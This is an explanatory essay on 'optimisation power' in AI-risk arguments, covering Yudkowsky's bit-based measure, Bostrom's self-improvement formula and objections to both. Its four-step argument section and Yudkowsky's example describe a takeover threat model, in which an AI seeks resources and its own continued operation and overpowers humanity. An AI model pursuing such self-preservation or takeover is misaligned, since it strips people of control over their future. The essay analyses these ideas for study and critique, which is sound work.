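# Optimisation power in arguments about AI risk, and the objection that it is not a real property

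## Why arguments about AI risk speak of optimisation power

Optimisation power refers to how strongly a system pushes the world towards outcomes that rank high on some ordering. The system may be a person, a firm, a chess program or natural selection. The term entered arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through blog posts that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote in 2008. Yudkowsky thinks that advanced AI could kill everyone, and he wanted to argue this without relying on the word "intelligence", whose meaning people dispute and which makes them picture a human mind. Some critics object that optimisation power is no more real than intelligence. Writers have used "optimisation power" for two different things, so judging the objection requires knowing which one they mean.

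### A drive to the airport

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines a local friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He cannot predict any of the turns, but he can predict before getting into the car that the drive will end at the airport, and he would predict the same if the friend lived in another part of town. Astronomers predict next year's position of Mars by working forward from its current position, whereas the passenger can predict the destination without working out the route. To do so, he needs to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans competently and knows the streets. Knowing the streets depends on the city as well as the driver, so the same driver might do badly elsewhere.

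The outcome space is the set of results that an analyst counts as possible, which in this example are the places and times at which the drive might end. A preference ordering ranks those results from better to worse. Here, reaching the terminal with an hour to spare ranks above reaching it as the gate closes, which ranks above being in a suburb after the plane has left. Optimisation means moving a state of affairs up such an ordering, whatever does the moving. A driver who takes the tunnel when the bridge is closed is optimising, and a driver who would also have coped with a flat tyre has more optimisation power.

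An ordering does not show how much better one result is than another, which can matter when results are uncertain. Suppose the back roads are certain to get the passenger there just as the gate closes, while the motorway gives an 80% chance of an hour to spare and a 20% chance of a missed flight. Ranking these three outcomes is not enough to choose a route. A utility function is enough, because it gives each outcome a number that reflects the size of the differences. If the spare hour is worth 10, the narrow arrival 9 and the missed flight 0, the back roads are worth 9 and the motorway averages 8. If the narrow arrival is worth only 5, because the passenger hates running, the motorway is the better choice. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so doubling all three numbers or adding 100 to each changes no choice. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) needed only an ordering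 to grade an outcome that had already happened, but he needed a utility function to grade a plan with uncertain results.

### Natural selection, minds and machines

Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008) uses the example of a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Almost none of the ways to arrange those atoms would make a vehicle, and most of the arrangements that would run are worse for a driver than the Corolla. Its designers hit a tiny target in a vast space of possibilities. The smaller the target a process can hit, the more powerful the process is, and Yudkowsky went on to measure that smallness in bits. This only requires the Corolla to be far better than what chance would produce, not the best possible car.

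This picture doesn't require a mind, and Yudkowsky's *Optimization and the Singularity* (2008) used it to compare very different processes. The post was part of a dispute with the economist Robin Hanson about how fast change would come after advanced AI. Its history begins with natural selection, which implicitly ranks more efficient replicators higher. Selection is slow, taking hundreds of generations to do anything and millions of years to produce a complex new design. Animal brains added little for a long time. A beaver builds dams and a bee builds hives, but neither could work out how to do the other's job, and whatever a cat learns is lost when it dies. Humans can invent a huge range of things and pass the results on in writing, and a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

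The next process in the series would be an AI that rewrites its own design. Yudkowsky argued that, until now, the thing that does the optimising has stayed nearly fixed while its products accumulated. Genes seldom alter how natural selection works (sexual recombination is one of the exceptions), and science has not rebuilt the human brain. A self-rewriting AI would have no such fixed part, so he saw no reason to assume that economic growth would follow its past curves once such an AI arrived.

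He also considered the objection that each further improvement might require exponentially more rewriting. He replied that a roughly constant pressure of natural selection produced humans from earlier hominids without needing exponentially more time for each step. This is weak evidence about machines, and he acknowledged that the comparison was an analogy, good at best for qualitative predictions. The history does support the more modest claim that optimisation processes can differ enormously in strength and speed. Calling them optimisation processes is itself approximate, since neither evolution nor any human has a consistent utility function.

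Optimisation is therefore a broader notion than intelligence. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky proposed that intelligence is *efficient* optimisation, measured by dividing optimisation power by the resources used. Evolution can build a butterfly, which no engineer can, but it has little intelligence by this measure because it uses so many lives and so much time.

One reason to prefer the new term was that it is broader. *Belief in Intelligence* calls "intelligence" "too narrow a term" for all the cases in which an observer can foresee the outcome but not the steps. The other reason was to avoid human connotations. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), Yudkowsky recalled that in 2002 he still started from the human mind when he imagined an AI. He lost the habit through trying to write a science-fiction story about something like an "Outcome Pump", a physical effect that optimises without thinking.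 Some writers also came to say "really powerful optimization process" instead of "superintelligence", because the longer phrase doesn't suggest consciousness or human motives. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), two of Yudkowsky's colleagues, spoke of the "optimization power" concept of intelligence. They based it on a definition by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they pointed to chess programs as proof that a machine need not be conscious to do this.

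Yudkowsky makes his bluntest case for speaking of optimisation instead of intelligence in *Optimization*. He imagines an AI that breaks into computer networks, builds molecular machinery and wipes out humanity. The people would be just as dead if someone insisted that the AI was mechanical and so "not really intelligent". He concluded that the notion of a powerful optimisation process is "necessary and sufficient" for discussing an AI that could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale. This does not imply that every powerful optimisation process is harmful, because the effect depends on which outcomes the process steers the world towards. He thought the notion was necessary because an AI with very little ability to steer the future could do neither much good nor much harm. This is plausible for harm that comes from the AI's own steering, but less so for harm that people do with weak systems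 as tools. The example also does not show whether someone who denies that intelligence is real has any better reason to accept that optimisation power is.

### Bostrom's formula

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the same words for something else in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He wanted to know how quickly a machine of roughly human ability might become vastly more capable, and Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, restates his model as an equation:

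dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the system's intelligence, O is optimisation power (the effort put into improving the system), and R is "recalcitrance" (its resistance to improvement). Progress doubles if the effort doubles and halves if the resistance doubles.

For a system that works on itself, Benthall writes the effort as O = αI + β, where β comes from outsiders such as a research team and αI comes from the system, which contributes more as it becomes more intelligent. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, growth settles to a steady rate and there is no explosion. Benthall says that Bostrom does not mention the possibility of rising recalcitrance, but this seems to be wrong. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* quotes Bostrom as granting that constant recalcitrance would fail near the physical limits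 of information processing, "if not sooner". *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, also reports that Bostrom finds diminishing returns for several ways of raising intelligence but still concludes in favour of a fast or moderate rise.

Benthall makes a stronger objection when he says that Bostrom gives no units for any of the quantities. The reading-group summary describes the equation as true by definition, and MIRI treats it as a toy model. Until someone can measure effort and resistance separately, people can use the formula to organise a discussion about speed, but they can't make predictions from it by itself.

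Yudkowsky uses "optimisation power" to mean a system's ability to steer the world, while Bostrom uses it to mean the effort that goes into improving the system. The two need not go together, since a laboratory can put ten thousand engineers to work on a program that never achieves anything, and a finished program that nobody is improving can still beat every human at chess. The two senses overlap after what Bostrom calls the crossover, the point beyond which a system does most of the work of improving itself, because part of what it steers is then its own design.

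Readers have confused Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's meanings of optimisation power. *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that a search through the index of Bostrom's book turned up no definition beyond the formula, which the post calls empty. It also objects that Yudkowsky's account cannot be used to track the pace of AI development, but Yudkowsky was grading outcomes, not measuring research effort. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) argues that a ceiling on optimisation power need not stop a system's intelligence from rising, since recalcitrance may fall. This is simple arithmetic with Bostrom's meaning, but with Yudkowsky's it would mean, strangely, that a system could keep getting better at steering the world after reaching the limit of its ability to do so.

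The first sense, steering the world towards outcomes, is the subject here.

### Prediction and steering

Yudkowsky later went back to the word "intelligence". In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) define intelligence by the work it does, much as a physicist might define an engine. A rocket motor and a hamster's muscles have almost nothing in common inside, but both turn other forms of energy into motion. On this view, anything is intelligent to the extent that it predicts and steers, where steering means optimisation. The stock market predicts share prices, in a narrow way, and the chess program Stockfish steers games towards checkmate, whatever its opponent tries.

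The two kinds of work differ in how they can be graded. Suppose a forecaster thinks that one outcome has an 80% chance and its opposite 20%. If the reward is simply the probability given to whatever happens, the forecaster does better by exaggerating. Claiming 100% for the likelier outcome scores 0.8 on average, while the honest answer scores 0.68 (the supplement gives 0.64 because it omits the second term). Rewarding the logarithm of that probability fixes the incentive, because a forecaster who claims certainty and is wrong then receives an infinite penalty. The logarithm is also the only rule that gives the same total score whether one asks about the colour of the sky and the wetness of the ground together or separately. Because there is roughly one good way to score predictions, and one world to check them against, two minds that start with the same information will tend to agree more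 as they improve.

Skill at steering brings no such agreement about where to steer. Two equally able generals may want opposite results. If Alice likes pepperoni and Bob likes pineapple, a pineapple pizza is a steering failure for Alice and a success for Bob, and an observer who does not know their tastes cannot tell who succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares support the point with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. In their rough statement of it, anything that pursues some outcomes over others is either inefficient or can be described by probabilities and a utility function. Observation can show that the probabilities are wrong but not that the utility function is, so the choice of which outcomes to pursue remains open.

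They conclude that developers can often correct an AI system's mistaken predictions with more data and computing power, because predictions can be checked against what happens. Nothing comparable corrects a system that pursues an outcome people dislike, and making the system more capable only makes it achieve that outcome more reliably. In their view, building a machine that only predicts would not avoid this problem, because predicting well itself requires planning. A physicist who wants to know how matter behaves, for example, has to design the experiment and find stronger magnets when the first ones fail.

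### The argument in four steps

Commentators divide Bostrom's case for AI risk in different ways. Benthall lists nine propositions, some of them his own additions. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map, builds the case on a thesis about the machine's means of control and two about its goals, while *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* starts from the premise that superintelligence is likely within decades to centuries. With optimisation power in place of intelligence, the core comes to this:

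1. People will probably build AI systems that have far more optimisation power than humanity, over most of the matters that decide who controls the future.
2. Strength in steering does not fix the destination, so such a system may well move the world up an ordering that people would reject.
3. On most orderings it helps to have more resources and to stay in operation, so the system will probably seek both, whatever else it is after.
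4. Where the system and humanity pull in different directions, the one with more optimisation power gets its way, and humanity loses control of its future or dies out.

The argument uses optimisation power in steps 1 and 4. Bostrom's formula supports step 1 by describing how it might come true quickly, through a machine improving itself. Benthall objects that a system can calculate no better than perfectly and no faster than its hardware allows, and that it has to interact with the outside world to get better data. He infers that self-modification alone is unlikely to produce an explosion. Even if he is right, step 1 could come true more slowly, with people buying the hardware and collecting the data.

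Step 2 concerns the ordering and would also hold for weak systems. Step 3 depends on range as well as strength. Stockfish plays chess better than any human can, but its moves cannot affect money or electricity. Step 4 relies most heavily on the concept, because it compares the optimisation power of a machine with that of a whole civilisation, across tasks as different as persuasion, engineering and war, and assumes that one of the two is greater.

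## Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power in bits

Comparing a machine's optimisation power with humanity's requires a way to measure both. Yudkowsky proposed one in two 2008 posts, *Optimization* and *Measuring Optimization Power*. His measure is based on the probability that chance would have produced an outcome at least as good. The lower the probability, the higher the score.

### From a ranking to a number

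Suppose the drive to the airport passes three junctions, and the driver can turn left or right at each. This gives eight routes with different endings, which the passenger ranks from best to worst. A driver who tossed a coin at every junction would be equally likely to reach any of the eight endings.

The friend gets the passenger to the second-best ending. The score depends on the fraction of endings that are at least as good as the one achieved. Here that is two of the eight, the best and the second best, so the coin-tossing driver would have had a one in four chance of doing at least as well. Halving 1 twice gives one quarter, so the result scores 2 bits. The best ending scores 3 bits, because only one ending in eight is that good. The worst scores 0, because every ending is at least as good.

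As a formula:

optimisation power = −log₂ (number of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved / number of all outcomes)

The base-2 logarithm counts the halvings, and the minus sign makes the count positive. Altair (2023), in *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, describes each bit as halving the remaining probability, so a result at the 50th percentile scores 1 bit and one at the 75th scores 2. A logarithm is convenient because the probabilities can be tiny. Twenty bits correspond to a one-in-a-million result and 40 bits to one in a trillion, and Yudkowsky thought that most optimisation processes go far beyond this. Someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need many more than a trillion attempts to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

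Some outcomes can tie in the ranking. For example, Altair ranks the eight possible results of three coin tosses by the number of heads. Three heads score 3 bits because only one of the eight results has that many, but a result with two heads scores only 1 bit because four of the eight have at least two.

The score depends only on the outcome. Altair also considers a rocket that carries samples home from another planet. If the goal is to have the samples safely on Earth, samples waiting on the launch pad rank no higher than ones that have blown up, even though the waiting samples may still get home. Likewise, a friend who makes two correct turns and then breaks down gets no credit for the turns.

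A high score also does not show that a task was hard. One commenter imagined a program that must print ten million binary digits with no two adjacent digits the same. Only two strings qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, yet a few lines of code can do it. A nice song stored in a file of the same length scores less, because many more strings would qualify, but composing one is much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the digits look easy only because a reader sees the short program at once. Someone who could only try random strings and check whether each one passed would find the digits harder than the song.

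### From counting to a baseline distribution

Counting outcomes works if they would all be equally likely without the optimiser, which is rarely true. Suppose the city's signs and one-way streets lead half of aimless drivers to the best ending and spread the rest evenly over the other seven. Reaching the best ending now scores only 1 bit, because an aimless driver would reach it half the time.

The general version therefore replaces the count with a baseline distribution, meaning the probabilities that the outcomes would have if the optimiser were absent or took a default action. Add up the baseline probabilities of all the outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, x, and take the negative logarithm as before:

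OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x)

| Ending achieved | Bits if all eight are equally likely | Bits if the best has a baseline chance of one half |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 3 | 1 |
| Second | 2 | 0.81 |
| Third | 1.42 | 0.64 |
| Fourth | 1 | 0.49 |
| Fifth | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| Sixth | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Seventh | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Worst | 0 | 0 |

Yudkowsky's posts allow for this, because he refers to a "measure" on the outcomes and treats counting as the simplest case. Altair made the baseline explicit in an earlier post, *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012), but admitted that he did not know how to construct it. He could not decide whether to imagine the optimiser's matter gone or still there but doing nothing. He found it easier to imagine the absence of an AI in a black box than that of evolution or a forest fire.

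To set the baseline, the passenger has to ignore what he knows about his friend but keep what he knows about the roads. He actually expects to arrive because he knows that his friend drives well, and measured against that expectation, arriving would score almost nothing.

People often use a different baseline without noticing. Yudkowsky suggests that they judge a machine's solution against whatever seems obvious to them, although a chimpanzee or a snail might never find it. In 2008 he gave this as one reason why many people said AI had made no progress. Programs that did far better than chance still found worse solutions than the ones people could see without effort.

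### From an outcome to an action

A single outcome can be luck. One coin-tossing driver in eight reaches the best ending and scores 3 bits without any skill. To grade the driver's action instead, take the expected value: multiply the score of each outcome by the probability that the action leads to it, and add up the results. *Optimisation Measures* (2023), a LessWrong post on the mathematics of such scores, puts Yudkowsky's proposal in this form:

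OP(a) = Σ P(x | a) × OP(x)

Here P(x | a) is the probability of outcome x if the driver takes action a, while OP(x) is still calculated from the baseline. In the example with eight equally likely endings, the friend might know a short cut that leads to the best ending half the time and to the worst the other half. The short cut scores ½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = 1.5 bits. A route certain to reach the second-best ending scores 2 bits.

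Pure chance scores above zero. *Optimisation Measures* proves that an action scores zero only if it is certain to produce the worst outcome. The coin-tossing driver averages about 1.09 bits over the eight endings, so the short cut scores only about 0.4 bits more than chance. With a very large number of equally likely outcomes, the average for chance rises to about 1.44 bits.

Because the score uses only a ranking of outcomes, an action can score well even though the passenger would be foolish to want it. A safe route that always leads to the third-best ending scores 1.42 bits, slightly less than the short cut. But the third-best ending may be nearly as good as the best, and in the worst the passenger may lose his job. *Optimisation Measures* gives a smaller example, with three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4. Getting the middle outcome for certain is worth 3 and scores 0.58 bits,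 while an even gamble between the other two is worth only 2 on average but scores 0.79.

In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky grades a plan with uncertain results by working out its expected utility and asking what fraction of the possible plans would do at least as well. If one in eight would, the plan scores 3 bits. The safe route therefore scores higher than the short cut whenever its expected utility is higher. The grader needs good probabilities to use this method. A mind that knows more than the grader may choose a plan that looks mediocre to the grader, who will then underrate it. The main sign of this error is that the mind keeps getting better results than the grader predicted.

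### Adding bits

Suppose the friend makes a second drive in another city, also with eight equally likely endings, and again reaches the second-best ending. The chance that a coin-tossing driver would do at least as well on both drives is ¼ × ¼ = 1/16, which is 4 bits, or 2 bits for each drive. The probabilities of independent events multiply, so their logarithms add. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, required any measure of information to add in the same way.

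But the sum is only right if "at least as good" means at least as good on each drive separately. A passenger might instead accept a worse ending on one drive for a better one on the other, and rank the pairs of endings by adding their positions, so that a best and a third-best ending tie with two second-best endings. Six of the 64 possible pairs, rather than four, are then at least as good as the pair achieved, and the score drops to 3.4 bits. Two best endings score 6 bits either way, because no other pair matches them. *Optimisation Measures* describes additivity as a natural requirement but leaves open how to formulate it for optimisation.

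Because bits add, repetition also raises the total. A machine that solves an eight-state puzzle perfectly scores 3 bits after one puzzle and 6 after two, though it has become no stronger. *Measuring Optimization Power* gives a similar example, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Its programmers only had to build it once, whereas Deep Blue had to optimise every game afresh. The average per task is therefore more useful than the total for comparing the strength of two systems.

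### Surprise and entropy

The score measures how surprised an observer who believed that no optimiser was present should be at such a good result. Statisticians already use the same formula. A P-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as the data observed, if some hypothesis and all the assumptions behind the test were true. Rafi and Greenland (2020), in *Semantic and cognitive tools to aid statistical science*, recommend converting it into an "S-value", −log₂(p), which researchers can compare with a run of heads from a fair coin. Huber (2025), in *Interpreting statistical evidence with S values*, gives the example of four heads in four tosses. A fair coin would produce this result with probability 1/16, so it provides 4 bits of evidence against the coin being fair. The common threshold of p = 0.05 corresponds to about 4.3 bits. Yudkowsky's measure is an S-value for the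 hypothesis that nothing is optimising, with "extreme" taken to mean high in the preference ordering.

Yudkowsky also compares the measure to entropy, which in physics is roughly the amount of disorder in a system. The total entropy of an isolated system does not fall, so an optimiser that makes one thing more orderly has to make something else less orderly. He imagines a switch that will save the world in one position and destroy it in the other, and nobody knows which position it is in. Forcing the switch to the safe position removes one bit of uncertainty about it, but physics requires that uncertainty to move elsewhere, perhaps into a photon of waste heat. Nobody cares about the photon, so disorder has fallen among the things that matter to the preference ordering. He argues that optimisation would be impossible if people cared about every photon as much as about the switch.

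Optimisation power only loosely resembles entropy because, unlike entropy, it depends on which endings are better. A driver who is certain to reach the worst ending removes 3 bits of uncertainty about the destination, the same as one who is certain to reach the best, but has an optimisation power of 0.

### Inferring a goal and a power together

All these calculations assume a known ordering, but an observer often has to work out the goal from behaviour. Any unlikely result scores highly if someone writes the ordering afterwards to put that result at the top. For example, thirty coin tosses will always produce some string, and that string scores 30 bits on an ordering that ranks it above all others, even though the tosses were random.

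Yudkowsky answers by treating the goal as part of the hypothesis. The observer uses some of the evidence to infer what the system prefers and some to infer how powerful it is, and then uses both to predict what happens next. The predictions have to be good enough to justify the extra complexity of the hypothesis. Minimum message length, a formal version of Occam's razor, makes this test precise. Someone sending a record of events can report each event separately, or can first describe a goal and a level of power and then report only what cannot be predicted from them. The goal is worth assuming only if this makes the whole message shorter, including the description of the goal.

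Suppose a stranger drives to one of the eight endings every morning. If all eight are equally likely, reporting an ending takes 3 bits. Naming one ending as his destination also takes 3 bits, so it saves nothing after a single morning. Suppose too that it takes another 5 bits to say that the stranger has a destination and always reaches it. If he drives to the same place three mornings running, listing the endings takes 9 bits and describing his goal takes 8, so the goal is now the shorter description. Describing a complete ranking of the eight endings takes more than 15 bits. With the same 5 bits added, the observer would need seven such mornings before this description was shorter than the list.

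In the comments on *Optimization*, Robin Hanson pointed out that an observer who will consider any preferences can explain any behaviour as optimising something, though he added that this seemed to cause little trouble in practice. Yudkowsky replied that most optimisers keep the same preferences for longer than it takes to observe them repeatedly, and that things of the same kind, such as people, often have similar preferences. He thought that expecting stable preferences would be enough even for aliens. It would not be enough for a system whose goals changed as quickly as the observer could collect evidence about them.

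Sometimes the observer can detect optimisation without knowing the final goal. In the same post, Yudkowsky imagines finding alien machinery whose cables are flexible superconductors that carry large currents at high temperatures. The observer can tell that the cables carry electricity very well without knowing what the aliens want it for.

### The objection from P-values

Yudkowsky wrote that his measure "plugs directly into Bayesian updating", because highly optimised events are strong evidence for an optimiser. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* replied that this repeats a known mistake about P-values. Bayes' theorem requires dividing the probability of the actual result with an optimiser by its probability without one. Yudkowsky's measure instead uses a tail probability, the chance of a result at least this good without an optimiser. This includes better results that did not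 happen and leaves out what an optimiser would have been likely to do.

The commenter imagined a case in which any optimiser would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit outcome would then be evidence that no optimiser was present, even though an outcome that good would occur by chance only once in 1,024 attempts.

The same thing can happen in the driving example. Suppose a competent friend reaches the best ending 99% of the time and is otherwise equally likely to reach any of the other seven. The best ending is about eight times as likely with this friend as with the coin-tosser. The second-best ending still scores 2 bits, but it is about 88 times as likely with the coin-tosser, so it is strong evidence that the friend was not driving.

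The commenter accepted that the measure would work if an optimiser were equally likely to achieve any number of bits. Each extra bit would then double the odds in favour of an optimiser, but the odds would not be even at zero bits. For example, if an optimiser might achieve anything from 0 to 100 bits with equal probability, and the outcomes form a continuous range, a 10-bit result favours an optimiser by about 15 to 1, rather than 1,024 to 1. Any result below about 6 bits favours chance.

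The objection is right about evidence. Rafi and Greenland give a similar warning about the S-value, which measures information against the hypothesis being tested but does not support any particular alternative. A passenger who sees every car arrive at the terminal can conclude that the drivers are not tossing coins at open junctions, but this may be because roadworks have left only one road open. Creationists make a related mistake when they argue that shaking a box of atoms would never produce a rabbit. Yudkowsky points out in *Optimization* that they are right about the box but overlook natural selection, which is not pure chance.

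The objection is much weaker when the measure is used to grade outcomes. If the passenger already knows who was driving and where the driver meant to go, he wants to know how rarely chance would have done at least as well, which is the tail probability, and doesn't need evidence that there was an optimiser.

### An ideal standard

Yudkowsky conceded that nobody can calculate exact optimisation powers for the vast majority of real problems. *Optimization* restricts exact measurement to small, formal domains. The drive has only eight endings to count, but scoring the Toyota Corolla would require knowing what share of all the ways to arrange its atoms would suit a driver at least as well. Yudkowsky called optimisation power a "gold standard" in the same sense as Bayesian updating over all hypotheses and finding the plan with the highest expected utility. Nobody can do either of these exactly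 in real life, but practical methods are attempts to approximate them.

The comparison is fair as far as calculation goes. But even with unlimited computing power, someone calculating the score would still have to choose a baseline and decide how finely to divide the outcomes. The score also leaves out the time and resources the optimiser used.

Some comparisons need no calculation. If one driver always does at least as well as another on the same trips, as ranked by the same passenger, his score is at least as high whatever the baseline. The same reasoning could show that one chess program is stronger than another without counting positions. It cannot rank two systems that are each better at different tasks, because the ranking then depends on how many bits each success is worth.

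## What the measure leaves to choice

Two people can watch the same drive to the airport, agree about everything that happened and still give the driver different scores. They may divide the possible outcomes differently, rank them by different goals, or disagree about what would have happened without a competent driver. They may also disagree about whether a driver deserves less credit for having a faster car. Yudkowsky's formula doesn't specify how to make these choices, and each can change the score a great deal.

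### How finely to divide the outcomes

In the drive with eight equally likely endings, the driver achieved the second-best, which scores 2 bits. The best ending is reaching the terminal with an hour to spare. Suppose the terminal has nine doors, and an analyst counts arriving at each door as a separate, equally good ending. There are now 16 endings, and ten are at least as good as the driver's, so counting them gives a score of −log₂(10/16), or about 0.68 bits. If the analyst had instead divided the worst ending into nine, one for each suburb where the car might get lost, only two of the 16 endings would be at least as good, and the same drive would score 3 bits.

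Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher who raised several objections to the measure in 2012, gave a similar example, based on a point by a commenter named Tim Tyler. A program has to print a whole number, the smaller the better, and it prints 0. If the printer can print up to ten digits, 0 is the best of ten billion possible outputs, and the program scores 33 bits. With a twenty-digit printer it scores 66, though the task is just as easy.

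An analyst can even add impossible outcomes to the list. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a LessWrong post that compares several measures, imagined a list with one outcome in which the laws of physics hold and a vast number in which they break. If there are a million outcomes in which they break, any system that prefers the laws to hold scores about 20 bits without doing anything.

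A fixed baseline distribution prevents these distortions. If the best ending has a baseline chance of one in eight, the nine doors split that chance equally, at 1/72 each, so the second-best ending still scores 2 bits. Outcomes that break the laws of physics have a baseline chance of zero, so avoiding them adds nothing to the score.

But the analyst then has to justify the distribution. Even treating every possibility as equally likely is a choice, because the result depends on how he describes the possibilities. Suppose the airport is 60 kilometres away and the car averages between 30 and 120 kilometres an hour, so the drive takes between half an hour and two hours. The friend takes exactly one hour. If every average speed in the range is equally likely, the chance of doing at least as well is two in three, and the friend scores 0.58 bits. If every journey time is equally likely, the chance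 is one in three, and he scores 1.58 bits. Speed and time describe the same drives, and the formula doesn't favour either, so the analyst needs to know what would happen without the friend.

### The world without the optimiser

It is sometimes easy to know what would happen without the optimiser. The discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* includes a robot that tidies a room. Its owner thinks the room would have only a 1 in 2,048 chance of ending up tidy without the robot, so when the robot tidies it, the score is 11 bits. If the owner had a flatmate who tidied the room every other day, that chance would be 1 in 2 and the score would be 1 bit.

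One participant worried that such a score must vanish as knowledge grows, since someone who understands the robot perfectly is not surprised by a tidy room. The reply was that the 11 bits come from the difference between the actual room and the same room without the robot, not from uncertainty about the robot. The score therefore rises as the owner becomes surer that the room would be untidy without it. An experimenter could replace the imagined room with real ones by preparing the same mess many times, with and without the robot, and recording the results. This works well for small scores. To confirm 11 bits, however, the experimenter would have to leave the room alone several thousand times to see it become tidy once or twice, and confirming 40 bits would take trillions of trials. High scores therefore have to rest on a theory of what would happen without the robot.

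The friend who drives to the airport is harder to remove from the baseline. The passenger expects his friend to correct for any detour, so if he imagines random turns without also forgetting the friend's competence, nearly every imagined drive still ends at the airport. If 95% of them do, the friend scores 0.07 bits. It is unclear how much else the passenger should forget. The friend may have filled the tank the night before and told the passenger when to leave. If those facts stay in the baseline, an aimless driver does better and the friend scores less.

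People can settle such details by agreement for one driver in one car. But a general procedure would have to identify the agent before removing it, so it could not use the score to identify the agent. The commenter who pressed this point hardest under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* called the choice of default distribution "the entire problem". Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and an analyst who can set the right baseline for both places already knows most of what the measure was supposed to show about difficulty. This objection seems right for unfamiliar systems, but too strong for a robot and a messy room.

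Armstrong found a related difficulty in matching outcomes. A full description of how the drive ended would include who was driving, so "arrived early with the friend at the wheel" and "arrived early with an aimless driver" are strictly different outcomes. The analyst has to ignore some details to treat them as the same. That is harmless for a taxi ride, but for a system that rebuilds a continent, it is much less clear which details belong to the system and which to the outcome.

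*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024), a paper from an AI safety research camp, compares the optimiser with a reference agent, which may do nothing. The optimiser's score depends on which reference agent is chosen. For example, a driver who does nothing on a motorway crashes. If such a driver reached the airport once in a million attempts, any driver who got there would score about 20 bits. Measured against a learner driver who gets there three times in four, the same arrival would score about 0.4 bits.

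The analyst also has to decide when to measure. Suppose the friend leaves the motorway early on to buy petrol. After twenty minutes the car may be in the sixth-best of eight positions, worth 0.42 bits, and an hour later in the best, worth 3 bits. A ranking gives only an order, so the analyst cannot average the car's positions over time and can only pick one, such as the best, worst or middle position of the trip. Scoring the best position favours systems that reach a peak once, and scoring the worst favours systems that prevent setbacks. Altair replied that only the later state should count, because if a goal depends on the past, the ranking of the later state will reflect that. This works for a drive, which ends, but a system that keeps running has no final state to score.

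### Easy goals and hard ones

Someone who only wants to watch television at home gets the best possible result every evening. If his evening could have gone in eight equally likely ways, he scores 3 bits, while a neighbour who struggles with an opera and achieves the second-best of eight results scores 2. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* was reluctant to credit the television watcher with much optimisation power. A realistic baseline would lower his score, since he would probably have ended up on the sofa anyway, but the score would still depend on what he wants. If he comes to prefer hiking and stays on the sofa out of habit, his score falls, although his evening is the same.

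The same commenter imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. Suppose that, without the buttons, the chance of the best world was 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ and the chance of an outcome at least as good as a taco was 1 in 2. Pressing the first button then scores 100 bits and pressing the second scores 1, though both take the same movement of a finger. The best fix is to use as the baseline a person who stands in front of the buttons and presses one at random. Choosing the better world is then worth 1 bit, and most of the remaining credit goes to whoever built the button. The right baseline depends on whether the analyst wants to grade the person's choice or predict what happens to the world.

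An AI can also have an enormous effect and still get a low score. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* described an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads on its next toss. It destroys the coin, then surrounds the sun with machinery to power endless checks that the coin is gone. Since the coin had about an even chance of not landing heads anyway, the AI scores about 1 bit. A low score on the AI's own goal therefore doesn't show that the AI is safe. An analyst could get a huge score for the same behaviour by ordering outcomes by how much of the solar system has turned into machinery, but would have to think of that ordering first.

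Armstrong made a similar point with two copies of one system. One is given the goal of writing a brilliant sonnet, and the other the goal of writing one while in the Andromeda galaxy. The first will probably succeed and the second will probably fail, so the first scores higher, even though the second is plausibly more dangerous because it needs a way to cross intergalactic space. A commenter objected that the second goal is a smaller target and needs more optimisation power. Both are right, because the second system would score very high if it reached Andromeda, but the chance that it might get there does not raise its score.

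Armstrong suggested measuring how well a system does when people try to stop it. If a system scores 20 bits when left alone and 18 against determined opposition, resistance achieves little. A fall to 2 bits would mean people can largely contain it. This measure suits the argument about AI risk better, because the last step of that argument concerns a conflict. Armstrong saw that the measure still fails for a powerful system with a nearly impossible goal, which would score low with or without opponents. He thought the difference between the two scores might be more informative than either, but a nearly impossible goal makes that difference small as well.

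### Wealth, time and brute force

In a comment on *Measuring Optimization Power*, Hanson asked how optimisation power differs from wealth and power, which also help people achieve unlikely goals. Another commenter imagined a village idiot who learns the password to a huge, forgotten bank account. He can now steer the world further than Einstein could, by thinking to type in a password that would not occur to Einstein. Armstrong accepted results of this kind, such as an idiot king having more optimisation power than a brilliant peasant, because he wanted to know how powerful a system actually is.

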